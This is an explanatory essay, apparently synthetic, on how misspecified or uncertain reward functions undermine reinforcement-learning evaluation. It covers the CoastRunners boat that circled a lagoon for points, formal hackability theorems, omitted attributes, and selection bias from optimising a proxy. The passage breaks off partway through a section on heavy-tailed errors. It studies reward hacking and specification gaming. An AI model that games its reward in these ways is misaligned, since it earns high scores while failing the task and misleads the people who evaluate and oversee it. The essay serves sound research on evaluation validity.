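# Reward misspecification and reward uncertainty as threats to the validity of reinforcement-learning evaluation

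## What does expected return measure, and when is it a valid measure?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase its total reward over time. Researchers have used the method to train programs that play Go and Atari games, control simulated robots and, in autonomous-driving research, steer cars. They usually judge an agent by its average total reward, the same quantity that training increased. Castro (2025) observed in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* that the field still typically measures its progress in accumulated rewards.

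A high total reward means success only if the designers rewarded the right things. Often they did not, or nobody can be sure whether they did.

### From rewards to expected return

The standard formal model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, write it as a list of six items, (S, A, T, I, R, γ). S is the set of states, or situations the agent can be in, and A is the set of actions. For a cleaning robot, a state might record where the robot is and which rooms are still dirty. T gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and action, and I gives the probability of each starting state. R is the reward function, which assigns a number to every step. The discount factor, γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight later rewards get. "Markov" means that the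 next state depends only on the current state and action.

A policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions: π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s. When an agent follows a policy from start to finish it produces one run, or trajectory, τ, with rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on. The return of that run is the discounted sum

G(τ) = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 1, the return is the plain sum of the rewards. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of its full value, and with γ = 0.9 it counts for almost nothing. The choice of γ can therefore change which policy has the higher return. Suppose one policy earns 1 point at once and another earns 2 points after ten steps. The slower policy's return is about 0.70 at γ = 0.9, below the faster policy's 1, but rises to about 1.81 at γ = 0.99. Castro notes more generally that if the same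 algorithm runs with two discount factors, it is unclear which of the two resulting optimal policies is better.

Chance enters most runs, so a single return is a poor summary of a policy. The expected return is the average over all the runs that the policy can produce, each weighted by its probability:

J(π) = E[G(τ)]

The expected return J can't be observed directly, but *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) explains that the mean return over a number of runs is an unbiased estimate of it. Return is called utility in utility theory and, with the sign reversed, cost in control engineering.

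Policy A is better than policy B according to J if J is higher for A. Comparing every pair of policies this way gives the policy ordering, a ranking of all policies from worst to best. A different reward function will typically give a different ordering.

Skalse and colleagues also use a second form of the same quantity, which makes the role of the reward function easier to see:

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a)

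The sum runs over all states and actions, and F(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s. The reward function assigns a value to each state-action pair, and the policy determines how often each pair occurs. In the simplest example from Skalse and colleagues, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, for rewards of 1, 2 and 3. If it cleans the attic and the kitchen, its return is 4.

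### The two jobs of the reward function

Most experiments use the same reward function to train the agent and to evaluate it. The agent learns from the rewards during training, and researchers then run the trained agent, add up its rewards and report the mean. If an error in the reward function gives some behaviour too much reward, training pushes the agent towards that behaviour and the evaluation counts it as an improvement. A separate measure might reveal the error, but the total reward cannot, because it doesn't distinguish reward earned by doing the task from reward earned through the error.

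OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case, an agent that learned to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most people take the aim of the game to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. However, the game does not directly reward progress round the course; players score by hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing, so they included the game in an internal benchmark of how well reinforcement-learning systems race. The score was then both the training signal and the measure of performance. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to catch them as they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, its score was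 on average 20 per cent above that of human players, and higher than any boat could reach by completing the course in the normal way.

Anyone who read only the benchmark score would have concluded that this agent raced better than people do. Watching the boat or counting finished races reveals the fault. Researchers use the terms "specification gaming" and "reward hacking" for behaviour that scores well on the reward as written but fails the intended task.

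DeepMind (2020) later explained the episode as a case of reward shaping, the practice of adding rewards that guide learning but do not themselves measure success. Shaping rewards can change which policy is optimal unless they have a special mathematical form, and on this account the points for the targets did change it. In OpenAI's account, nobody had added any rewards, because the points were the game's ordinary score. Whether or not the points count as shaping, both companies agree that the agent could get more reward by going round in circles than by racing.

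Some benchmarks partly separate the training signal from the evaluation measure. In the Arcade Learning Environment, a standard collection of Atari 2600 games, agents usually train on discounted rewards clipped to the range from −1 to 1, so they receive the same reward whether the game awards 1 point or 1,000. Researchers then report the undiscounted game score. Castro notes that this differs from the objective most agents optimise, but grants that the difference may be desirable as a kind of test setting. Both measures still come from the same game, so if its score is the wrong thing to measure, as it was in CoastRunners, removing the clipping and the discount does not fix the problem.

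### Intended reward, proxy reward and task metric

Three quantities are easy to confuse. The intended reward, which many papers call the true reward, is the reward function that would express what the designers or users want, if one exists. The proxy reward is the function that the computer evaluates. A task metric is a measure of success, such as the number of races finished, that people use to judge an agent that learned from a different reward.

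*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, a 2026 paper, starts from the premise that in practical settings the intended reward is not directly accessible. Learning runs on a proxy, which designers either write by hand or fit to human feedback, and that feedback may be noisy, inconsistent or dependent on context. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) then defines a reward gap, Δ(s, a), as the proxy reward minus the intended reward for a given state and action. If one puts this gap into the sum over visits above, and writes Jₚ for the expected proxy return and Jᵢ for the expected intended return, the error in an agent's score is

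Jₚ(π) − Jᵢ(π) = Σ Δ(s, a) × F(s, a)

The error in an agent's expected return depends on its policy as well as on the reward function. If the reward is too high in some states, the error does not affect the score of an agent that never visits them, but it may account for most of the score of an agent that visits them repeatedly.

In the cleaning robot example, such a gap can reverse a comparison between two robots. Suppose the owner values cleaning each of the three rooms at 1, but the proxy gives a reward of 1 for the attic and 0 for the bedroom and kitchen. A robot that cleans only the attic has a proxy return of 1, and a robot that cleans only the bedroom and kitchen has a proxy return of 0. Under the intended reward, their returns are 1 and 2, so the second robot is better.

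*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) argues that a reward function for a complex environment is likely to be misspecified, whether people write it or infer it from data. The paper studies one common error, in which a proxy rewards states that are only useful as means to the goal. For example, a chess program that earns points for capturing pieces may learn to capture pieces and still lose the game. In the paper's simple example environment, rewarding such states even slightly leads to severe misalignment.

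A task metric gives some protection against a misspecified reward because the agent did not train on the metric. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) presented a set of small test environments, some of which pair the visible reward with a separate performance function. Two deep reinforcement-learning agents of the time, A2C and Rainbow, learned with some tuning to optimise the visible reward quite well but did badly on the performance functions. The designers had expected this, because neither algorithm has a mechanism for coping with a wrong reward. The experiment shows that an agent can do well on one measure and badly on the other, but it does not estimate how often this happens elsewhere. A task metric can also differ from the intended reward, because whoever chose what to count may have left things out.

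An agent can behave badly even when its reward function is not at fault. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a teaching exercise built on a small gridworld, demonstrates this by varying the reward for ending in a pit. At +5, the pit is a poor choice under the written rewards, but the learning agent goes there anyway because it has learned too little and settled for a convenient shortcut. At +20, above the threshold of 7.774 where the pit becomes the best choice, the exactly computed optimal policy leads into the nearest pit, and the learning agent arrives at the same policy in all ten runs. The two agents look identical from the outside, and *Q-Learning Lab* at first mistook the +5 case for reward hacking.

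Expected return only partly separates the two cases. At +5, the agent falls short of the best attainable return, so comparing its return with the optimum reveals the weak learning. A return of +20 is already the maximum, so an evaluator can see that something has gone wrong only by knowing what the grid was for.

### A wrong reward and an uncertain one

It is often unclear which of several possible rewards is right, whereas the CoastRunners score was clearly the wrong measure of racing. Knox and colleagues found flaws in nearly all the published driving rewards they examined, and they also explain why the correct reward is rarely clear. The value of a car journey depends on progress towards the destination, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on people outside the car. Someone has to turn each of these into a number and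 then combine the numbers into one. The people with a stake in the result include passengers, manufacturers, regulators, cyclists and residents, and the weight due to each may differ between regions and even between contexts for the same car. Knox and colleagues found no research on how to measure how well a given reward function matches these people's interests.

The robot's owner can be in the same position if she hasn't decided whether cleaning the attic is worth 1 or 3. If every other room is worth 1, a policy that cleans only the attic returns 1 or 3, while one that cleans the bedroom and the kitchen returns 2. Neither candidate reward contains a mistake, but the better policy depends on which one she chooses.

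When people know that a reward is wrong, they can repair it, but until they do, the returns measured under it are weak evidence about the task. If they are instead uncertain whether the reward is the intended one, there may be nothing to repair. The results are then conditional on this reward being the intended one, and it would be useful to know whether the agent would be judged differently under the other candidate rewards. Researchers rarely state this condition when they publish a return.

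### Reliability and validity

Measurement theory distinguishes the reliability of a score from its validity. A score is reliable to the degree that repeating the measurement gives the same result, and valid to the degree that it supports the conclusion people draw from it. Work on evaluating reinforcement learning has dealt mainly with reliability because the results were highly unstable.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) ran one algorithm, TRPO, ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, changing only the random seed, which determines the program's chance decisions. They then averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two average learning curves differed significantly (t = −9.09, p = 0.0016), although the same algorithm had produced both. The 95 per cent confidence intervals were also wide when they compared different algorithms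 on HalfCheetah. DDPG had a mean return of 5,037 (3,664 to 6,574), and ACKTR had 3,888 (2,288 to 5,131). *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) pointed out that all the deep reinforcement-learning papers Henderson and colleagues had reviewed, as well as their own, used five seeds or fewer.

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, asked whether new independent runs would lead to the same findings. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on the 26 games of the Atari 100k benchmark, then drew small samples from these runs to imitate the results available to a typical study. Papers in the field commonly used 3 to 10 runs, and the informal view was that 20 or 30 were enough. The median score, the usual summary on this benchmark, needed closer to 50 to 100. Since few laboratories can do that many runs, Agarwal and colleagues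 recommended reporting an interval instead of a single number, and summarising results by the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the scores, which becomes stable with fewer runs.

Such methods answer the question of reliability well, and they leave the question of validity where it was. The reason is visible if one splits the error of a reported score into two parts:

mean score − Jᵢ(π) = [mean score − Jₚ(π)] + [Jₚ(π) − Jᵢ(π)]

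The first bracket is sampling error, which shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of runs, so a hundred times as many runs make it about ten times smaller. The second bracket is the gap between proxy and intended return, which does not depend on the number of runs. Five hundred runs of the CoastRunners boat would have given a very narrow interval around its score for circling in a lagoon, but would not have reduced this gap.

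In a game where people want a high score, the second bracket may be close to zero, and then the random seeds and confidence intervals are most of what matters. Readers go wrong when they have the same confidence in results from tasks where the reward only roughly captures what someone wants.

Psychologists faced this difficulty long before computer scientists did, and they call something that can't be observed directly a construct. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies two classical requirements for measuring constructs to the capabilities of language models. Different measures of the same construct should agree (convergent validity), and the pattern of agreement should distinguish that construct from others (discriminant validity). Both requirements also apply to returns, and the CoastRunners score met neither. If return measures racing ability,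 it should vary with lap times and races finished, and an agent should not be able to raise it through a skill unrelated to racing.

The best recent count of how often benchmark designers provide evidence of validity covers language models, not reinforcement learning in general. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of the articles, 53.4 per cent presented evidence for the construct validity of their benchmark, and only 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The first figure is generous, since it includes cases in which the designers merely suggested that their benchmark captured users' intentions better. The coding also required considerable judgement, and reviewers agreed only moderately on the 46 papers that were read twice (a kappa of 0.524,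 where 1 is perfect agreement). Even so, many benchmarks seem to have been published with little evidence that they measure what they are meant to measure or that differences between results are reliable. Crude scoring errors can result. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) reports a scorer that gave a fabricated set of records the same score as the correct set, 0.987.

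### Three conclusions that people draw from returns

Validity attaches to a conclusion, and the same return can support one conclusion and fail to support another. Three are common.

The claim that an agent does a task well is about its level of performance. A return of 5,037 on HalfCheetah means little by itself, so researchers supply reference points. On Atari, they typically rescale scores so that a random agent gets 0 and an average human gets 1. Rescaling makes scores easier to interpret, but it cannot correct a reward function that rewards the wrong behavior; the boat in the lagoon, for example, scored higher than the human reference.

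Claiming that one agent is better than another requires only ranking the two policies correctly. The ranking can still be correct when the size of the returns is wrong. For example, if the designers double every reward by mistake, both returns double and the better agent stays ahead. But the ranking can be wrong even when both returns look reasonable, as with the two cleaning robots. An average may also hide the difference that matters. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) compared specialist models, each the best at one level of difficulty, and found that their averages over five levels were nearly identical, although the gap between the best model and the rest was much wider on harder tasks.

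"This algorithm is better than that one" is the broadest claim. An algorithm produces a different agent each time it runs, so *Let's Play Again* (2019) separates the variability of one trained agent from the variability between training runs. A claim about algorithms has to hold across both. It also has to hold across tasks and scoring methods, where small choices have large effects. Castro compared two well-known algorithms, DQN and Rainbow, on different subsets of Atari games and found that the ranking could change dramatically with the subset. Agarwal and colleagues traced the apparent lead of CURL over an older algorithm, DER, to the scoring protocol in the CURL paper. Under the same protocol, DER scored far above CURL's published results.

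Researchers who propose new methods mostly want to draw this third conclusion, but a misspecified reward can distort it, and running more seeds and more games does not correct the distortion. The comparison favours whichever algorithm is better at raising the proxy return. A weaker learner that never found the lagoon would have scored lower on OpenAI's racing benchmark, even if its boat had finished every race.

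## Which errors in a reward function change the ranking of agents?

Suppose a company is choosing between two delivery robots. On an average day, robot A makes 10 deliveries and has 0.2 collisions, and robot B makes 12 deliveries and has 1.0 collisions. If the engineers set a reward of +1 for each delivery and −1 for each collision, A scores 9.8 and B scores 11, so B looks better. If they set the penalty at 5 per collision instead, A scores 9 and B scores 7, so A looks better.

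If the penalty is c, A's return is 10 − 0.2c and B's is 12 − c. The returns are equal at c = 2.5, with B's higher below that value and A's higher above it.

More test runs would give a better estimate of how often each robot crashes, and so of the collision penalty at which the robots tie. If B really had 0.9 collisions a day, for example, they would tie at about 2.9 instead of 2.5. But more runs cannot show whether the right penalty is above or below the tie point, because whether a collision is as bad as one lost delivery or five depends on what people care about.

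Some errors are harmless here. If the right penalty is 2 and the engineers wrote 1, both returns are too high, but B is still ahead. Because expected return is a sum of rewards multiplied by visit counts F, it is possible to say which errors matter. Subtracting one robot's return from the other's gives

J(B) − J(A) = Σ R(s, a) × [F_B(s, a) − F_A(s, a)]

An error in the reward therefore affects the comparison only in states and actions that one robot visits more often than the other. If both robots spend the same time at the charging station, the reward for charging can be badly wrong without changing the difference between them. Where the visits differ, the ranking reverses if the error more than cancels the better robot's true lead. In the example, B's lead is 2w − 0.8c, where w is the reward for a delivery. With w and c both at 1, the lead is 1.2. If each weight may be wrong by up to e,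 the lead can shrink by at most 2.8e, so B stays ahead if e is below about 0.43.

### Changes that leave every ranking intact

Some changes to a reward function can't alter the order of any two policies. The simplest is positive scaling, which multiplies every reward by the same positive number.

Potential shaping is less obvious. It uses a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to each state, and adds to each reward a term that depends on the state s that the agent leaves and the state s′ that it enters:

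R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole run, these terms cancel except for −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, because the agent loses on leaving a state the same discounted amount it gained on entering. The policy does not affect the starting state, so every policy's expected return changes by the same amount.

Suppose that γ is 0.9 and that Φ is 2 while a robot carries a parcel and 0 otherwise. Picking up a parcel then adds 1.8 to the reward, each further step with it subtracts 0.2, and handing it over subtracts 2. On a trip of three steps the discounted sum is 1.8 − 0.18 − 1.62 = 0. If the engineers added the bonus for picking up but left out the subtractions, the ranking could change, because a robot could collect the bonus repeatedly by lifting and putting down the same parcel, much as the CoastRunners boat collected its points.

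Redistribution over next states shifts reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward. If one crossing in ten at a certain junction ends in a collision, the engineers can subtract 5 from the reward for each collision there or 0.5 for each crossing. Each policy's expected return is the same under both rules.

In an environment with finitely many states and actions, where every state is reachable, two reward functions give the same ordering of policies if and only if they differ by potential shaping, positive scaling, redistribution or a combination of these. Any other change to the reward changes how at least two policies compare, even if it only makes or breaks a tie. Skalse and Abate proved the theorem in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), and *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) restates it in the form given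 here.

The theorem holds for one environment and one discount factor at a time, and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) includes this condition in its statement of the theorem. If traffic thins out and only one crossing in twenty ends in a collision, the penalty of 0.5 per crossing is twice the average collision penalty per crossing, and the two rules no longer agree. The parcel bonus also depends on the discount factor. Without discounting, the bonus over the three-step trip adds up to 1.8 − 0.2 − 2 = −0.4, and longer trips lose more, so a robot that carries parcels further is at a disadvantage. Researchers who train with a discount and report undiscounted scores should therefore leave shaping rewards out of the reported score.

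These invariances also explain why one can't compare raw returns earned under different reward functions. As *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes, potential shaping shifts every policy's return by one constant and redistribution leaves returns as they were. If two reward functions give the same ordering of all policies, their returns are therefore related by

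J₂(π) = k × J₁(π) + b

with k positive. The numbers k and b are accidents of how somebody wrote the reward, and they can make a return as large or as small as one likes. Percentages are no safer. B's 11 is 12 per cent above A's 9.8, but if shaping adds 100 to both returns the lead falls to about 1 per cent, although neither robot has changed. Rescaling against two reference scores, as on Atari, removes both k and b, provided that those scores come from the same reward function.

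When the orderings differ, rescaling the rewards cannot make them agree. If one company reports 11 for robot B under the mild penalty and another reports 9 for robot A under the severe one, comparing the scores does not show which robot is better under either rule. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues point out that two reward functions can be numerically very close and still order policies in opposite ways, so directly measuring the distance between them can also mislead.

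### Hackable pairs of rewards

Skalse and colleagues gave the idea of a dangerous difference between rewards a formal definition in their 2022 paper on reward hacking. Two reward functions are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Two reward functions are hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the return under one function and lower it under the other. If no pair of policies does this, the functions are unhackable, even if one gives equal returns to two policies and the other gives them different returns. Relative to robots A and B, reward functions with collision penalties of 1 and 5 are hackable, while those with penalties of 1 and 2 are not.

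An unhackable pair is uninteresting if the two functions are equivalent, meaning that they order the policies identically, or if one of them is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same return. Skalse and colleagues proved that no other unhackable pairs exist if the set contains all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random. Under that condition, a non-trivial proxy that is cruder than the intended reward must contradict its ordering of some policies. The paper's abstract gives a stronger version of the result, in which one of the two functions has to be constant, but the theorem also allows equivalent functions.

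Adding a third robot to the invented example shows how randomness can make two rewards rank policies differently. Robot C is cautious and makes 6 deliveries a day with no collisions. Penalties of 1 and 2 both rank the three robots B, A, C. Suppose the company tosses a weighted coin each morning and sends out B with probability p, and otherwise C. The average return is 6 + 5p at a penalty of 1 and 6 + 4p at a penalty of 2. The coin-tossing policy therefore beats A when p is above 0.76 at the lower penalty, but only when p is above 0.9 at the higher one. With p = 0.8, it scores 10 against A's 9.8 at a penalty of 1, but 9.2 against A's 9.6 at a penalty of 2, so the two penalties are hackable once random choices between robots are allowed.

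The same reasoning works for any two reward functions if policies may depend on the past. Suppose the functions are unhackable and neither is trivial. Then one policy is best under both and another is worst under both, and under each function some mixture of these two has the same return as any given policy. If the mixtures for a policy differed between the two functions, a mixture halfway between them would beat that policy under one function and lose to it under the other, which contradicts unhackability. The mixtures must therefore be the same, so the two functions order all policies identically.

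Most agents follow stationary policies, which depend only on the current state, and the shortcut fails for these. Skalse and colleagues use the example of a hallway, where choosing left or right once and keeping to it is different from choosing again at every step. Their proof for stationary policies treats each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. The return is a weighted sum of those coordinates, so all policies with the same return lie on a flat surface, and each reward function has its own stack of parallel surfaces. Where a surface from one stack cuts across a surface from the other, there is a direction in which one return rises and the other falls. If the set of policies has any volume, it contains two policies separated by a small step in that direction, and these form a hackable pair. The two rewards can therefore be unhackable only if their surfaces coincide.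 Because the surfaces are flat and parallel, they then coincide everywhere, so the two rewards produce the same ties and, being unhackable, the same order.

The theorem still applies when we compare only sensible policies, such as all those whose return is within some small distance of the best or all those that are nearly deterministic, because both sets have volume. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves the theorem in a different way, using the fact that the return is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities. This implies that if two returns always rise together in one small region of policies, they rank all policies the same way.

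The theorem applies to coarse grading, a common error. Skalse and colleagues illustrate it with a smooth, bell-shaped reward and a step-shaped proxy. In an invented example, three outcomes are really worth 0, 0.4 and 1, and the proxy is a pass mark that scores them 0, 1 and 1. An agent that always produces the middle outcome has a proxy return of 1 and an intended return of 0.4. An agent that produces the worst and best outcomes equally often has a proxy return of 0.5 and an intended return of 0.5. The proxy ranks the first agent higher, although the second is better on average.

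### What changes when only a few agents are compared

An evaluation compares finitely many agents, and the theoretical results are more favorable for finite sets. Skalse and colleagues showed that for any reward function and almost any finite set of policies, there is another reward function that is non-trivial, not equivalent to the first, and unhackable with respect to it. The proof gradually turns the original function into its own negative and stops when two policies that the original ranked differently first tie, before any preference has reversed.

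In their cleaning robot example, the owner values each of three clean rooms at 1, but the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot must follow one of the eight fixed plans (each room either cleaned or not), the proxy never reverses the ranking of two plans, because no plan has a higher proxy return than one that cleans more rooms. The ranking can reverse if the robot may vary its plan from day to day. A robot that cleans the attic and the kitchen on nine days out of ten, and nothing on the tenth, has an average proxy return of 0.9, while one that cleans only the attic every day has 1. Their intended returns are 1.8 and 1.

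Ignoring differences in importance is also safe only when the differences are small enough. Suppose the proxy values each room at 1. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, the proxy reverses no pair of plans. If the kitchen is worth 3, cleaning it alone is better than cleaning the attic and the bedroom, which are worth 2.5 together, but the proxy ranks cleaning the two rooms higher. Skalse and colleagues suggest that a proxy can leave out details as long as the omitted details together matter less than any single detail that remains, but they warn that it is generally not obvious what a safe proxy looks like.

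Their theorem for finite sets needed a repair that matters for head-to-head comparisons. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* points out that the theorem fails if the visit counts of all the policies lie on one line. The paper treats this as a minor oversight, because larger sets of policies rarely have that property. But two points always lie on a line, so a comparison of just two agents always has it. Such a comparison has no intermediate case in which the reward ties some agents but still distinguishes others. As the collision penalty rises from 1, the order of A and B stays the same until the penalty reaches 2.5, where they tie and the reward no longer distinguishes any agents in the set. Above 2.5, the order is reversed. Adding robot C makes the penalty of 2.5 an intermediate case, in which A and B tie at 9.5, C stays behind at 6, and no pair has swapped.

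Knowing that some safe proxy exists does not tell an evaluator whether the proxy in use is safe. A finite set of agents helps with this if their intended returns all differ, because there is then a smallest gap between any two returns, and an error that is small enough relative to that gap does not change the ranking. Among all stochastic policies there is no smallest gap, so even a tiny error reverses some pair, unless it is one of the harmless changes or makes the reward trivial.

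Because returns are weighted sums, there are orderings of policies that no reward function can produce. In a small environment with two states and two actions, Skalse and colleagues counted 24 ways to order the four deterministic policies, and reward functions could produce only 12 of them. For the same reason, a reward function can misrepresent a reasonable request. A robot's owner might want the bedroom and kitchen cleaned and not mind whether the robot also cleans the attic. If the reward is a sum over rooms, cleaning all three can tie with cleaning the bedroom and kitchen only if cleaning the attic earns no reward. A robot that cleans just the attic then scores no better than one that does no work, which the owner did not ask for.

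### Attributes that the reward leaves out

Leaving something out of a reward function gives it a weight of zero. If the engineers had counted deliveries but not collisions, B would have won by 12 to 10, which is the wrong ranking if a collision is worse than 2.5 lost deliveries. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies when such an omission is ruinous.

In their model, the world has L attributes, and a person's utility increases with each of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, which the model represents by a constraint under which raising one attribute uses up resources and lowering another frees them. The person gives a robot a proxy that covers fewer than L attributes, and the robot increases the proxy's value step by step for as long as it can.

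If the process converges, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the robot could lower an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. This would increase its score, so the process would not have converged.

The minimum values of the omitted attributes may be tolerable. But the main theorem shows that full optimisation of any incomplete proxy eventually drives utility below any given level if two conditions hold. First, for every level of utility, the states that are both feasible and at least that good must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Diminishing returns typically produce the first condition, because as an attribute grows,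 each further unit adds less utility or uses more resources.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but put only the first two into the proxy. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. The best possible state has every attribute at 5, for a total utility of 20. If no attribute can fall below zero, the state with the highest proxy has revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each and the others at zero, for a total of about 14.1. Whether users end up worse off than before depends on where the system began. In their example, it starts with high diversity and well-being, and utility rises at first, levels off and then falls below its starting value.

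This result is more specific about the ranking of agents than the hackability theorem, which guarantees only that some pair of policies swaps places between the proxy and intended rankings. The fully optimised agent is at the top of the proxy ranking but, if the conditions hold, it falls below an agent that does nothing in the intended ranking. An evaluation could easily include both agents.

But the conditions are demanding. Many omitted attributes cannot fall below some minimum. The CoastRunners boat could not finish fewer than zero races, so its failure was limited, although its ranking was still wrong. The robot must also optimise the proxy fully, which few training runs do. And if the robot can hold the omitted attributes constant, any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is an equal gain in utility. A proxy can even be safe for small changes if it includes the attributes that add the most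 utility per unit of resource in the current state, and if the robot never wastes resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell conclude that people should revise the proxy as the situation changes. Their result also suggests that evaluators can trust an incomplete reward more when comparing agents that behave much like the existing system than when comparing agents that behave very differently from it.

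### How much this matters for an ordinary evaluation

The hackability theorem shows only that a misranked pair exists somewhere in a huge set of policies, and the pair may include a policy that nobody would ever train. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a dishwashing reward that would undervalue a policy that solves climate change. They say this hardly matters, because an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to learn such a policy. They call their own definition arguably too strict and stress that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking.

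The definition also counts every reversal equally, however small. If the engineers use a collision penalty of 1 when the right figure is 3, the evaluation ranks B above A. At the right penalty, A scores 9.4 and B scores 9, so choosing B loses 0.4 of reward a day. Skalse and colleagues propose that future work ignore reversals below some threshold ε. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* develops this idea for a different kind of error, in which the reward is right but the simulator's probabilities for the next states are wrong. Such errors can also reverse rankings, which is a reason for caution about any robot tested only in simulation.

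The core of that argument also applies to rewards. Suppose the proxy is never wrong by more than d on any single step. Then no policy's return is wrong by more than d/(1 − γ), the discounted sum of an error of d at every step. If one policy leads by more than ε under the proxy but trails by more than ε under the intended reward, the errors in the two returns must together exceed 2ε, so at least one of them exceeds ε. No such reversal can happen if d/(1 − γ) is at most ε. For example, if γ = 0.99, the step error is at most 0.01 and returns run from 0 to 100, two policies can swap places only if they are within 1 point of each other under at least one of the two rewards.

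A reward function that is slightly wrong in every state mainly threatens the ranking of agents with similar scores. Omitting an attribute from the reward function is more dangerous because the resulting errors need not be small. The reward is exactly right in most states but may be badly wrong in a few, and an agent that visits those often can score much higher than it should.

One can also apply the definition to only the policies that matter. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), which likewise calls the definition "particularly strict", uses a set of two policies, the optimal policy for the current proxy and a reference policy, and proves that its proxy is not hackable relative to that set. For an evaluator comparing five agents, only ten pairs matter. But if the five were trained on the proxy, they are more likely than arbitrary policies to behave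 in ways that it rewards too highly.

Errors in the weights do not affect some comparisons. A robot with 12 deliveries and 0.2 collisions a day is at least as good as A and B on both measures and better than each of them on one, so it ranks first whatever positive weights the engineers choose. The ranking could change only if they left out something relevant, such as how often a robot blocks the pavement for people in wheelchairs.

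## Why does optimising a reward make it a worse measure?

The agents in an evaluation come from a training algorithm that has searched for policies with high proxy returns, so they are not a random sample of policies. A policy can earn a high proxy return by doing the task well or by doing something that the proxy overrates, and the search selects for both.

### Picking the highest of a hundred scores

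Selection makes a reward a worse measure even when no learning takes place. Suppose a company has 100 candidate policies and keeps the one with the highest proxy return, U = V + X, where V is a policy's intended return and X is the error in its score. Suppose also that V and X are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The proxy is then right on average, and its correlation with the intended return is about 0.71.

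The sum of two such quantities has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's expected proxy return is 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.5. V and X contribute equally to the sum, so half of that expected return, about 1.8, is intended return and the other half is error.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. If both parts are normal with mean 0, then

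E[V | U = u] = u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

The errors of the 100 candidates average out to zero, but the winner's error tends to be positive because a large positive error helped it to win. Searching more candidates increases the overstatement. The best of 10 candidates has an expected proxy return of 2.2 and an expected intended return of 1.1; for the best of 10,000, these are 5.4 and 2.7. More test runs do not remove this gap, or any other gap between proxy and intended return.

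The overstatement can also reverse a comparison. Suppose another team developed a policy without using this proxy, and its intended return is 2.0. Its expected proxy return is also 2.0, so it scores about 1.5 points below the company's winner on the proxy, although its intended return is slightly higher. The company still benefited from selecting on the proxy, because its winner is much better than the average candidate, and under these assumptions a wider search always finds a better one.

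### Errors with heavy tails

That conclusion depends on the shape of the error distribution. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. When the sum of a normal quantity and a heavy-tailed one is very large, the heavy-tailed part nearly always accounts for most of it. Suppose V is still standard normal but X follows Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is heavy-tailed. A candidate with a proxy return of 3 then has an expected intended return of about 1.0. At a proxy return of 20, the expected intended return is only about 0.2, because an error of nearly 20 is far more likely than an intended return that high.

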